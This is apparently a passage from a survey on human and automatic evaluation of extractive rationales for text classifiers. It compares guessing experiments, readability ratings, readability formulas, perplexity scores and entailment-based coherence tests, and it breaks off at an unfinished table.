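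In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) gave people three fragments of a text and asked which class it belonged to. The texts were positive or negative Amazon product reviews and scientific abstracts from computer science, mathematics or physics. A confident answer earned 1 point if it matched the model's class and lost 1 if it didn't. An unsure answer earned or lost 0.5, and "no preference" scored 0. Three random words, the baseline, averaged 0.06 on the reviews and 0.07 on the abstracts, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for three words that LIME chose.

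Length alone can't explain the difference between these results and those of Shen and colleagues. A rationale could beat random words more easily in the study by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, because three random words reveal almost nothing, whereas a random tenth of a long review may well contain an opinion. The extractors also differed. LIME selects words whose removal makes the predicted class less likely, and in an accurate model these are often words that people associate with the class.

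Other methods did much worse with single words. Words chosen by relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the layers of the network, scored 0.13 on the reviews and 0.26 on the abstracts. Phrases of two to four words from the same method scored 0.26 and 0.44. Part of that gain came from showing more text, since random phrases also beat random words. On the abstracts, random phrases scored 0.29, slightly more than the single words from relevance propagation. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing the context around the words that such methods choose.

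*The Explanation Game* is further evidence against a simple rule about length. In this 2020 study, two annotators guessed the sentiment of 200 film reviews from the selected words alone, shuffled and shown as a word cloud. They were right 88 per cent of the time with the five words that had the highest attention weights, but only 73 per cent with five words chosen by gradients. With rationales produced by the design of Lei and colleagues, which averaged 39 words, they were right 75 per cent of the time. Shuffling may have harmed these longer rationales more, because it broke up their phrases.

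### Rationales from current models

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of either Feng and colleagues' experiment or Shen and colleagues' with rationales chosen by a current language model. The findings about readers don't depend much on the age of the models, because nobody can tell which team "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" refers to, whichever program removed the name. But a current model may no longer treat "Broncos" as the least important word.

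*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) provides indirect evidence on how newer models handle incomplete text. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered questions from which a program had removed certain kinds of words. A mild version left out words like "the", "of" and "and", and stricter versions kept only nouns, verbs and numbers, or only nouns and numbers. As more words were removed, accuracy fell, in the worst cases below 10%, and most of the models wrote longer answers.

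Deleting words clearly affected these models, unlike the ones that Feng and colleagues tested. But the two results are hard to compare because Feng and colleagues deleted only words that the model didn't need, while the program in the newer study deleted words by grammatical type, regardless of importance. Searching for the smallest fragment that preserves a current model's answer might still produce something unreadable. The newer study also had no human readers.

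### What a correct guess shows about understanding

The word clouds show how little a person may need to understand to guess a label correctly. Someone who sees "awful", "boring" and "waste" in any order will guess that a review is negative, without knowing what the reviewer found boring. But a cloud doesn't preserve word order, so "not", "good" and "bad" could come from "good, not bad" or from "bad, not good". A correct guess is therefore good evidence that the snippet conveys the label, but weaker evidence that the reader knows what the snippet says, as the "life-affirming" example showed.

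People can also guess correctly because the selection gives the answer away. *The Explanation Game* trained one extractor together with a simple program that had to recover the classifier's label from the selected words. People who read this extractor's selections, which averaged 2.7 words per film review, matched the classifier's label 96.75 per cent of the time, the best result in the study. But an extractor that knows the label can pick a word like "great" from a positive review even if the classifier didn't rely on it. To limit this, the researchers showed the extractor the label only some of the time and barred it from selecting very common words, which could have served as a code for the label.

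The same method failed on SNLI, where the simple program recovered the classifier's label 93.5 per cent of the time but people did so only 58 per cent of the time. The extractor and the program evidently relied on signals that meant little to people. Tests that use a program in place of readers therefore call for caution. For instance, *READER* (2026) presents a system that detects AI-written text and writes out its reasons. In its test, a separate language model recovers the verdict from those reasons, even after words that state the verdict are removed. This shows that the reasons contain information about the verdict, but not that a person would find it.

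Rationales marked by people can also leak the label. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) reports that a model predicted the label almost perfectly from human rationales for SNLI. It attributes this to leakage, meaning that the marks carry information about the label beyond what the marked words mean. One possible source is the rule that people marked nothing in the first sentence of a neutral pair, so anyone who noticed the pattern could answer "neutral" whenever that sentence was blank. *The Explanation Game* removed the neutral pairs before testing people with these rationales. Leakage may also contribute to very high scores, such as the 99 per cent that Jain and colleagues report for people guessing from human rationales for film reviews.

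If the model is wrong, a snippet that conveys its label will lead the reader to the wrong conclusion about the text. Half of the texts Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used were ones the model had misclassified with high confidence. For these, LIME's three words still scored 0.64 on both datasets, so people usually chose the same wrong class as the model. This is a good result if the snippet is meant to show what the model concluded, but it misleads people who read the snippet instead of the document, and they can't detect the error without the rest of the text.

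A wrong guess can be just as ambiguous, because readers may understand a snippet and still be unable to tell the label from it. "The film runs for three hours" is clear, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer liked the film. It could still be a faithful rationale for "negative" if the classifier had learned to associate long films with bad reviews.

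## Experiments in which people rate how readable the snippet is

Ratings can show whether readers found a snippet clear, which a guessing test can't. But they are weak evidence of usefulness unless the same readers also try to use the snippet. Jain and colleagues collected ratings and labels together when they tested their FRESH system in 2020.

### The study by Jain and colleagues

Participants worked on two tasks. In the first, they decided whether a film review was positive or negative. In the second, they decided whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage was correct, using examples from the MultiRC dataset. In one example, the question is what resulted from Finland establishing its own language, and the proposed answer is that this opened up opportunities for more people and diluted ties with Sweden. The snippet is two sentences about Finnish becoming a national language.

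The researchers picked 100 texts at random for each task and compared seven kinds of snippet. These were the human rationale and two kinds each from random selection, the design of Lei and colleagues, and FRESH, one made of consecutive words and the other of scattered words. The snippets were about 30 per cent of a film review (roughly 240 words for a typical review) or 20 per cent of a MultiRC passage (roughly 60 words), far longer than the ten-word lists in some of the guessing experiments.

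Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read each snippet without the rest of the text. They chose a label, rated their confidence, and then rated how easy the snippet was to read and understand. Jain and colleagues counted a snippet as correctly labeled if at least two of the three workers chose the right label, and they averaged the ratings.

| Snippet | Films: correct | Films: confidence (1–4) | Films: readability (1–5) | MultiRC: correct | MultiRC: confidence (1–4) | MultiRC: readability (1–5) |
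|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 99% | 3.44 | 3.82 | 87% | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| Random, consecutive | 84% | 3.18 | 3.80 | 65% | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered | 65% | 2.09 | 2.07 | 58% | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues, consecutive | 88% | 3.39 | 4.17 | 57% | 2.90 | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues, scattered | 84% | 2.97 | 2.90 | 66% | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| FRESH, consecutive | 92% | 3.31 | 3.88 | 69% | 2.78 | 3.68 |
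| FRESH, scattered | 87% | 3.23 | 3.63 | 65% | 2.60 | 2.50 |

### Consecutive words are easier to read

Readability ratings depended mainly on whether the words were adjacent in the source. On MultiRC, consecutive words scored between 1.10 and 1.44 points higher than scattered words from the same source. On films, the difference was 1.73 points for random text and 1.27 for Lei and colleagues' design.

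Letting a model choose the passage made much less difference. The largest gain over random consecutive text was 0.37 points, for Lei and colleagues' design on films. The other three gains were below 0.2 and could be due to chance, given how much the ratings varied.

The scattered words that FRESH chose from film reviews are an exception: they were rated 3.63 for readability, only 0.25 below the consecutive words it chose. Many of the highest-scoring words in these reviews may have been next to each other, as in "not good".

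The human rationales for film reviews scored no higher than random consecutive text, and lower than the consecutive snippets from Lei and colleagues' design. This is probably because people mark several separate passages. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) reports that annotators marked about eight of the 32 sentences in an average review. Readers of the rationale have to jump between passages, while a random block of 240 words is continuous.

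Other studies also suggest that people find isolated words hard to understand. In *More Than Words* (2021), explanations made of whole sentences took less mental effort than those made of single words and let people label texts more accurately, although neither kind always helped. Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, often called highlighted words confusing or arbitrary.

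### Readable snippets that don't help

Readers rated random consecutive text and human rationales from film reviews almost equally readable, at 3.80 and 3.82. But they got 16 of the 100 labels wrong with the random text and one wrong with the human rationales, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. A random passage may well summarize the plot, which is easy to read but doesn't reveal what the reviewer thought.

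On MultiRC, people rated the consecutive snippets from Lei and colleagues' design much more readable than the scattered ones (3.63 against 2.19), but they were right less often with them (57 per cent against 66). With 100 items each, the nine-point gap could be due to chance. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 22 points to a gain of about 4, so a large improvement in accuracy is unlikely despite the large improvement in readability. Because 57 per cent of the MultiRC test items have the same label, someone who always gave that answer without reading would have been right about as often as the people who read the consecutive snippets.

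Readability and accuracy are still related. In five of the six comparisons, readers were also more accurate with consecutive words than with scattered ones, and for random film text the difference was 19 points. People can't get much from words they can't follow, so a very low readability rating suggests that a snippet may be useless, though a high rating is much weaker evidence that it's useful.

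Asking readers how confident they are doesn't solve this problem. Across the six kinds of MultiRC snippet other than the human rationales, average confidence correlates at 0.96 with average readability and −0.15 with accuracy. Six averages are too few for a precise estimate, but readers were most confident with the kind of snippet on which they were least accurate. They seem to have felt sure of their answers when the text read smoothly. The film results can't show whether confidence follows readability or accuracy, because the two mostly rose together there.

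Chan and colleagues treat low confidence as a sign that a rationale is hard to understand. They showed five annotators 50 sentences from film reviews, with the rationale highlighted in each, and asked which sentiment the model had predicted. Of the models compared, annotators were most confident about A2R+P (2.83 out of 4), but they named its prediction only 41 per cent of the time. Its highlights resembled human rationales, but its predictions were often wrong, so annotators tended to name the correct sentiment, with some confidence, when the model had predicted the opposite. Their confidence reflected how clear the sentence was to them and did not show whether they had identified the model's prediction.

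### Majority votes and strong baselines

The accuracy figures in the study by Jain and colleagues describe groups of three, and a group usually does better than its members. If each reader is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.75 this gives 0.84, the score for random consecutive text from film reviews. If readers tend to get the same snippets wrong, voting helps less, so a typical individual was probably right between 75 and 84 per cent of the time. Voting may partly explain why Shen and colleagues, who counted each person's answer separately in their length experiment, found lower scores for random text of similar length.

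Even so, random text came close. FRESH's consecutive snippets beat it by 8 points on films and by only 4 on MultiRC, and the 4-point gap is well within chance for 100 items. Opinions are spread throughout a film review, but the answer to a MultiRC question may be in just one or two sentences, which random text can easily miss. Random text did score lower on MultiRC than on films, but the extractors did too.

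Readers who saw the human rationales judged 87 per cent of the MultiRC answers correctly, so a short snippet could contain what they needed. The extractors evidently often selected the wrong sentences, and presenting those sentences as a continuous passage couldn't make up for that.

Jain and colleagues point out that readers did about as well as the trained model when both had only the rationales. On MultiRC this is a low standard, since the model scored 0.68 even with the full passage.

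### What the question asks

The workers answered the question "How easy is the passage to read and understand?", which combines ease of reading with ease of understanding. "It is published by Sun Media" is very easy to read, but on its own it doesn't tell the reader what "It" refers to. One reader might reasonably rate the sentence "very easy" and another "difficult". The advantage of consecutive words could therefore come mostly from smoother wording rather than better understanding.

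The rest of the form may also have affected the ratings. Workers judged readability last, after choosing a label and stating their confidence, so those who had found an answer may have remembered the snippet as easier to read. The instructions also warned them that some passages "will not make sense", which may have made them more forgiving of broken text. Readers in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) received a stronger warning that words like "not" might be hidden to trick them.

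Workers rated their confidence from 0 ("I guessed randomly") to 3, but the published averages use a scale of 1 to 4. On the published scale, readers shown random scattered words from MultiRC averaged 2.56, between "a little confident" and "pretty confident". They were right 58 per cent of the time, about as often as someone who always gave the more common answer.

In *Bridging Context Gaps*, Mohanty, Xuan and colleagues (2024) had participants rate readability and understandability separately. The participants rated excerpts that people had chosen from recorded group conversations, which aren't rationales but have the same problem of missing context. For understandability, they judged how well they could grasp the speaker's meaning without the rest of the conversation. For readability, the lowest rating meant rare words and complex structures. Other questions covered completeness (whether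 key information was missing) and cohesiveness (whether the sentences fitted together).

Participants rated the excerpts on scales from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.43 for understandability, 3.40 for readability, 3.23 for cohesiveness and 3.07 for completeness. The first two averages are almost identical, so participants may not have distinguished much between those qualities. But when a language model added background from the whole conversation, completeness rose by 0.89 and readability by only 0.50, a difference that a single combined question would have hidden.

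Separate questions only help if people can tell them apart. A participant in *Let the CAT out of the bag* (2021), who had to judge whether explanations were complete, sufficient and understandable, asked, "Are those things different?" Describing what the lowest and highest ratings mean, as Mohanty and colleagues did, helps somewhat.

Researchers sometimes collect separate ratings and then merge them. In *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020), 20 participants rated each explanation on how easy it was to understand, how much it revealed about the model, its size, and its relevance. The published score is the average of all four ratings, so being short could offset being hard to understand. The participants were researchers and postgraduates in AI or related fields, who may follow explanations that other people find confusing.

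A rating's name can also be misleading. In *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation* (2019), seven graduate students marked explanations as "coherent" or "incoherent" based on whether the explanation accounted for the model's prediction. A single word like "awful" could therefore count as coherent, even though it has no parts to fit together.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people judged descriptions of how an input would have to change for a model to decide differently. They answered separate questions about understandability, plausibility and detail, and could choose "I don't know". That option would also be useful in studies of snippets, because a reader who can't make sense of one otherwise has to pick a number.

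*Towards Empowering Consumers through Sentence-level Readability Scoring in German ESG Reports* (2026) asked participants only how well they understood a sentence, from "not at all" to "very clearly". Participants could see three neighbouring sentences but rated only the target. In the training and evaluation sets, more than two thirds of the sentences received the highest rating. These ratings can therefore identify the least clear sentences, but can't rank the ones that share the top rating. Seeing the neighbouring sentences may also have raised the ratings, so the ratings don't show how clear each sentence would be on its own.

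### Asking which explanation is better

People can also compare two explanations rather than rate one at a time. Strout and colleagues showed workers two copies of the same film review, each with three sentences highlighted, and asked which highlights better supported the review's label, or whether the two sets were equal. One set came from a model trained on human rationales, and the other from a model that selected sentences by attention weights alone. The test covered 166 reviews that both models had labelled correctly.

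Workers preferred the model trained on human rationales for 43 per cent of the reviews and the attention model for 20 per cent, and judged them equal for 36 per cent. In a second test, they preferred the attention model's sentences to three random ones for only 57 per cent of the reviews, preferred the random ones for 16 per cent and saw no difference for 27 per cent.

Because both sets consisted of whole sentences shown within the review, the preferences mostly reflect what the sentences said rather than how readable they were. For one positive review, the attention model's top choice began "archer is also bound by the limits of new york society", which is easy to read but describes the plot. The other model's top choice was "the performances are absolutely breathtaking."

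However, a preference doesn't show whether either option is good. Workers were supposed to choose "equal" whether both sets supported the label well or neither did, so the 36 per cent of reviews rated "equal" could include many with two poor explanations.

### An expert reads extracts from court cases

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, the most recent study of this kind, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked a legal expert to judge extracts with no surrounding text. They trained a model to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then extracted rationales from ten cases, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. They used two methods, Brinner and Zarrieß's MaRC and ISR, which tries several ways of scoring words and picks the one with the largest effect on the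 model's prediction.

The expert judged whether all the extracts from a case, taken together, supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to reach it. ISR's extracts met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven.

The main reason was that the expert often couldn't make sense of the extracts, which included "stated that, based" and "non-enforcement (section 74)". For one Russian case, ISR produced 25 fragments, such as "agreement . 7 . on" and "gift . b . annulment". A reader can tell that the case involved a flat, a gift and an eviction in Moscow, but not who did what to whom or whether anyone's rights were violated.

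These fragments limit the finding that consecutive words are easier to read. Namazov and colleagues set ISR to select only runs of at least five consecutive tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks), but many of the fragments still begin at the end of one numbered paragraph and stop just after the start of the next. Badly placed cuts can leave a five-token fragment without a complete clause, whereas in a 60-word block they damage only the first and last sentences.

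More text alone would not have solved the problem. A second expert, who knew that the court had found a violation, marked rationales in the same ten cases. The expert marked 3,959 tokens in 91 passages, about 44 tokens per passage, while MaRC selected 5,183 tokens in 168 passages, about 31 each. The human rationales were shorter in total, but Namazov and colleagues report that they were far more sufficient. The expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which kept the events in order.

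The study is recent, but its model was based on LEGAL-BERT, a small language model from 2020, so the fragments don't show what a current model would select. The judgements also came from one person reading ten cases, although a fragment like "agreement . 7 . on" is clearly unreadable.

### How well raters agree

Raters agree more on labels than on ratings. Jain and colleagues report that their workers agreed on over 84 per cent of film labels and 89 per cent of MultiRC labels. They don't correct these figures for chance, and two people guessing at random between two labels will agree half the time. They also don't report agreement on confidence or readability.

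Chan and colleagues report low agreement between raters, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25 for guesses about the model's prediction, 0.13 for confidence and 0.16 for how well the rationale matched the prediction. The values are low partly because this form of kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as complete disagreement, just like ratings of 1 and 5. Averages over many snippets can still be fairly stable when raters disagree, since individual differences partly cancel out, but a rating of a single snippet by two or three people is much less reliable.

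Comparisons have a similar problem. Strout and colleagues required at least two workers to agree on each review, and the first three workers were enough for over 90 per cent of the reviews. Even if workers chose at random among the three possible answers, at least two of the first three would agree 78 per cent of the time.

Namazov and colleagues had four lawyers work through twelve pilot cases to settle what it means for an extract to "support" a conclusion. Only one expert then judged the extracts, so the study can't show whether another would have agreed. Of the three language models compared with the expert, Llama 3.1 agreed most closely, with a kappa of 0.40 for sufficiency and 0.29 for support. With only 30 sets of extracts, the 95 per cent interval for sufficiency ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to substantial. All three models are well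 behind today's best, so the result is weak evidence of whether a current model could stand in for a human rater.

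## Measuring fluency and coherence from the text itself

Collecting reader ratings is slow and expensive, so researchers often compute a score from the wording of an explanation. The oldest scores are based on counts of words and syllables. Others use a language model to estimate how natural the wording is, or check whether sentences contradict each other. Nearly all of these scores were designed for complete texts, and a snippet is often incomplete on its own.

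### Readability formulas

Flesch Reading Ease, published in 1948, is still one of the most widely used formulas:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words).

A higher score means easier text. Scores from 60 to 70 indicate plain English that 13- to 15-year-olds can follow, and scores from 30 to 50 indicate text that requires a college education. The formula comes from school reading tests, which didn't use fragments. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* that the score reflects the grade at which half of the pupils got 75 per cent on a standard set of reading lessons. The table applies the formula to some of the snippets discussed earlier.

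| Text | Condition | Flesch score |
|---|---|---|
| did | Conveys nothing | 121.2 |
| film good | Reverses the meaning | 120.2 |
| not good | Conveys the right label | 120.2 |
| The film is not good | Complete sentence | 117.2 |
| It is published by Sun Media | "It" has no referent | 73.8 |
| The Ottawa Sun is published by Sun Media | Makes sense on its own | 61.2 |
| gift . b . annulment | Unreadable | 64.8 |

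The formula gives its highest possible score to "Did", the only word left of a question about Tesla in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. It rates the fragment from a court case as plain English. "Film good" scores the same as "not good" and three points higher than the sentence whose meaning it reverses. Replacing "It" with the newspaper's name makes the Sun Media sentence understandable on its own, but lowers its score by more than 12 points because "Ottawa" has three syllables.

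When a rationale consists of scattered snippets, someone also has to decide where the sentences end. Sixty words averaging 1.5 syllables each score 19 on Flesch Reading Ease as one long sentence, but 74 with a full stop after every sixth word. The punctuation used to separate the snippets can therefore affect the score more than the choice of words.

Two other common formulas estimate the school grade, or years of schooling, that a reader needs, so lower scores mean easier text:

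Dale-Chall = 0.1579 × (percentage of difficult words) + 0.0496 × (words ÷ sentences) + 3.6365

Gunning Fog = 0.4 × (words ÷ sentences + percentage of complex words)

Dale-Chall counts a word as difficult if it isn't on a list of words familiar to younger pupils. Gunning Fog counts a word as complex if it has three or more syllables. If all the words in the running example count as familiar, Dale-Chall gives 3.74 for "film good" and 3.88 for the full sentence, and Gunning Fog gives 0.8 and 2.0. All three formulas therefore rate the misleading fragment as easier. Word order doesn't affect any of them, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" get the same score.

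*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), a survey, lists fluency, redundancy and coherence among the factors that affect readability. The formulas measure none of these directly.

### How well the formulas match readers

Even for complete texts, the formulas' scores match people's ratings only moderately. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.37 for Dale-Chall, 0.29 for Flesch and 0.21 for Gunning Fog. These figures are imprecise because there were only 60 summaries, and the true value for Flesch could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.51.

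One summary, about a breath test for "acute respiratory distress syndrome", shows why the scores and ratings diverge. Most of the formulas put it at college level or above, but readers gave it 4.05 out of 5 for ease, probably because it explains that the syndrome is a very serious lung disease. The formulas count that explanation only as more words.

*Readability Reconsidered* (2025) reports stronger results from five other datasets, with absolute rank correlations for Flesch between 0.32 and 0.58. Some of this agreement may come from the subject of a text rather than its wording. An article about monetary policy is likely to have longer words than one about a football match, and people may find it harder for other reasons.

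Gruteke Klein and colleagues separated the two by using news articles that language teachers had rewritten in simpler English. They tracked the eye movements of 638 adults as each read some paragraphs in the original version and others in the simplified one. They measured how much simplification helped by how long readers looked at words, how many words they skipped and how often they looked back. They then tested whether a formula's score changed most for the paragraphs and sentences where simplification helped most. The formulas predicted the changes in reading poorly, and most did worse than when the researchers compared texts on different subjects. Two commercial systems used in schools also did badly.

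Eye movements show how easily people read, not whether they understood. Gruteke Klein and colleagues note that in several studies of adult native speakers, large differences in reading ease had almost no effect on comprehension scores.

The formulas are still somewhat informative about large collections of complete texts. For *ELI-WHY* (2025), Joshi, He and colleagues had GPT-4 answer "why" questions for people with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. The average Flesch scores were 53.8, 45.5 and 34.7, in the expected order, and the scores correlated with the level that people thought each answer was written for. But scores at each level had a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a single answer's score is a poor guide to its intended reader. A score for a snippet of a few words is even less informative.

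### Likelihood and perplexity

A language model can estimate how natural a text is from the probability of each word given the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the text:

p(S) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Since no probability is greater than 1, adding words to the end of a text can never raise its likelihood and almost always lowers it. Raw likelihood therefore favours short text, even when it sounds odd. Suppose a model gives "film" a probability of 0.0001 as the first word and "good" 0.001 after it. The likelihood of "film good" is then 0.0000001, or one in ten million. If the five words of "The film is not good" have probabilities of 0.05, 0.002, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.03, each is more predictable than either word of the fragment, but their product is six in a billion, about 17 times lower.

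Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the n words:

perplexity(S) = p(S)^(−1/n).

Lower values mean more predictable text. With the same invented probabilities, the fragment has a perplexity of about 3,160 and the sentence about 44, so the sentence now scores as far more natural.

Perplexity has problems of its own with snippets. The first word has no context, so in a two-word snippet half of the average depends on how often texts begin with that word. A rare name also raises perplexity. "He stole a VIVO X9" would probably look less natural than "he stole a phone", though both are good English. A corrected score called SLOR deals with rare words by subtracting the log-probability that the words would have from their frequency alone:

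SLOR(S) = (1/n) × (ln p(S) − ln pᵤ(S)),

where pᵤ(S) is the product of the words' frequencies. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite earlier work in which SLOR matched people's ratings of sentence fluency well.

Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it. Perplexity on the news articles in the eye-tracking study was 49.0 with the smallest of 32 models and 8.4 with the one that predicted the text best. Perplexities from papers that used different models are therefore not comparable.

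Of these text-based measures, predictability is the best supported by evidence from readers. Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that average surprisal, the logarithm of perplexity, was generally the best predictor of how much simplification helped. Better language models did not predict this benefit more accurately. When they predicted reading times directly, without controlling for subject, the models with higher perplexity matched readers more closely.

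But predictable wording can still mislead. Dropping "not" from "The film is not good" leaves "The film is good", which is at least as natural. "It is published by Sun Media" should also have low perplexity, because sentences often begin with "It". High perplexity can indicate that words don't belong together, but perplexity can't show that a "not" or a referent is missing from a sentence that remains grammatical.

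### Grammar checkers

A grammar checker searches for known kinds of error, such as a missing capital letter or a misplaced comma. Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein (2021), in *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing*, used one to check explanations that a program had edited, and also removed every sentence without a verb. The verb rule, if applied to rationales, would delete "not good" and "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", which readers can easily understand, but keep "It is published by Sun Media".

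The checker also missed serious errors. One text it had checked contains "said deaths decreased, but" followed by a full stop. In another, the words "only as" in a police description of some men are followed by a pair of quotation marks with only a comma between them. The program had deleted the words that belonged there.

### Coherence as entailment and contradiction

A text made of fluent sentences can still be incoherent. One way to test for this is to compare pairs of sentences with an entailment model, which is trained for tasks like SNLI. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, defined three kinds of coherence in terms of entailment and contradiction. For an explanation with sentences e₁ to eₙ and a claim C, they are:

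- **Strong global coherence:** every sentence eᵢ entails C.
- **Weak global coherence:** no sentence eᵢ entails the negation of C, so none contradicts the claim.
- **Local coherence:** no sentence eᵢ entails the negation of another sentence eⱼ, so no two sentences contradict each other.

A good explanation of why a claim is false has to contradict the claim, so it would fail both global tests if they were applied literally. Kotonya and Toni therefore counted false claims as neutral when their explanations contradicted them.

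The explanations came from journalists and from two summarisation models, one trained on health articles and the other on articles about other subjects. Five people judged 25 explanations of each kind, and three entailment models evaluated the whole test set. The table gives the percentage that passed each test, with the range across the three entailment models.

| Explanations | Strong: people | Strong: models | Weak: people | Weak: models | Local: people | Local: models |
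|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 76.8 | 1.3–8.7 | 98.4 | 75.9–87.6 | 65.6 | 52.1–55.2 |
| Trained on other subjects | 53.6 | 0.5–8.3 | 88.8 | 76.4–89.5 | 58.1 | 48.0–51.3 |
| Trained on health | 60.4 | 0.6–7.6 | 76.8 | 76.2–89.7 | 59.3 | 60.1–64.6 |

Kotonya and Toni conclude that entailment models are a poor substitute for human judges on strong global coherence but a reliable substitute on the other two properties. They add that a larger study is needed to confirm this. They are clearly right about strong coherence. A sentence in an explanation usually supports the claim only together with other sentences, and people probably gave credit for relevance where the definition requires proof.

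The conclusion about the other two properties is weaker than it looks, because it compares overall percentages. A person and a model could each pass 60 per cent of the explanations without passing the same ones. The models also ranked the sources differently from people, who found the journalists' explanations the most locally coherent, while all three models ranked those from the summariser trained on health articles highest. People often disagreed with one another too. On the other summariser's explanations, their agreement corrected for chance was between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the type of question.

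For extractive rationales, the larger problem is that local coherence only rules out contradiction, so unrelated sentences pass. The three sentences about the steak-eating contest would also pass, because they don't contradict each other, even though they suggest the wrong winner. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (2024) extends the definition to contradictions among any number of statements, but still doesn't require the statements to be connected. The extended definition would catch "all her films are long", "this is one of her films" and "this film is short", which conflict only when all three are taken together.

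Weak global coherence could help with "film good", since the entailment model should find that it contradicts the claim that the reviewer disliked the film. Readability formulas and perplexity scores cannot do this because they don't use the label. But the test depends on how the entailment model classifies a fragment, and Feng and colleagues found that such a model often gave the same answer when only one or two words of a sentence were left. The test would also miss the "life-affirming" snippet, which supports the correct label but misrepresents what the reviewer wrote.

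### Better scores without clearly better explanations

Jolly and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether these scores improve along with readers' judgements. They edited extracts from professional fact-checks to make them more fluent, then collected automatic scores and human judgements. They used two datasets, LIAR-PLUS, which contains political claims, and PubHealth, which Kotonya and Toni built.

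For each claim, a trained model selected six sentences from a journalist's long commentary (five for PubHealth) and also predicted the verdict. A second program then edited the extract for 220 steps. At each step it picked a phrase at random and deleted it, moved it or inserted a word before it. It scored the result as

fluency^1.5 × meaning × shortness^1.4 × names^0.95.

The fluency score was the likelihood of the text under GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The meaning score measured similarity to the original extract, the shortness score was higher for shorter texts, and the names score was the number of named people, places and organisations. The program kept an insertion only if it raised the total score by more than 10 per cent, but it could keep a deletion that lowered the total by up to 3 per cent.

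The published formula for fluency uses the raw likelihood, with no correction for length. Removing ten words with an average probability of 0.1 would multiply the likelihood by ten billion, overwhelming the other terms. Jolly and colleagues set a minimum of 40 tokens to prevent the program from cutting too much. But the editing shortened the LIAR-PLUS extracts only from 136 tokens to 119 on average, and it sometimes inserted words, so the program they ran may have corrected for length.

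Finally, the text went through the grammar checker and then through Pegasus, a summarisation model that paraphrased it. In good cases, this fixed damage caused by extraction. For example, one extract about face masks began with a faulty batch before explaining that the European Union was sending masks to health workers. The edited version put the explanation first and dropped a sentence that began with an unclear "It".

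Flesch scores rose at every stage:

| Text | LIAR-PLUS | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted sentences | 58.82 | 48.63 |
| After editing and grammar check | 60.21 | 53.79 |
| After paraphrasing | 66.34 | 61.39 |
| Journalists' own short explanations | 58.81 | 49.29 |

Dale-Chall scores improved too, for example from 8.67 to 7.97 on PubHealth. On LIAR-PLUS, paraphrasing accounted for about four fifths of the gain in Flesch score. By this measure, the final texts were easier to read than what the journalists had written.

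Jolly and colleagues also tried choosing sentences by gradient scores from a model that predicted only the verdict, which is closer to the way many rationales are made. These extracts started lower, at 53.33 and 45.20, and rose to 62.13 and 60.07, but people judged only the other set of extracts.

Two annotators for each dataset compared 40 extracts with their final versions. They saw the claim and the verdict but didn't know which text was which. Fluency covered grammar and whether the text told a coherent story. The table shows how often each annotator preferred each version, and the rest were ties. The published table repeats the label "Fluency" for its last two rows, which appear to be the overall ratings.

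| Dataset and annotator | Fluency: extract | Fluency: final version | Overall: extract | Overall: final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-PLUS, 1 | 40.0% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| LIAR-PLUS, 2 | 77.5% | 15.0% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| PubHealth, 1 | 35.0% | 52.5% | 35.0% | 62.5% |
| PubHealth, 2 | 20.0% | 72.5% | 25.0% | 67.5% |

On PubHealth, both annotators found the final versions more fluent, which is consistent with the scores. On LIAR-PLUS, the first annotator preferred the final versions in 23 cases and the extracts in 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second preferred the extracts by 31 to 6, which could not be. Jolly and colleagues report that their system did better on fluency for LIAR-PLUS, but the two annotators together chose the extracts more often. Both also seem to have preferred the extracts overall.

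Lost information may be part of the reason. For LIAR-PLUS, the annotators judged that the extract covered the important points better in 42.5 and 40 per cent of cases, and the final version in 0 and 5 per cent.

In a second task, the annotators saw a claim with one version of the explanation and decided whether the claim was true or false, or whether the explanation was insufficient to tell. There were 30 explanations of each kind.

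| Dataset and annotator | Extract: right / wrong / insufficient | Final version: right / wrong / insufficient |
|---|---|---|
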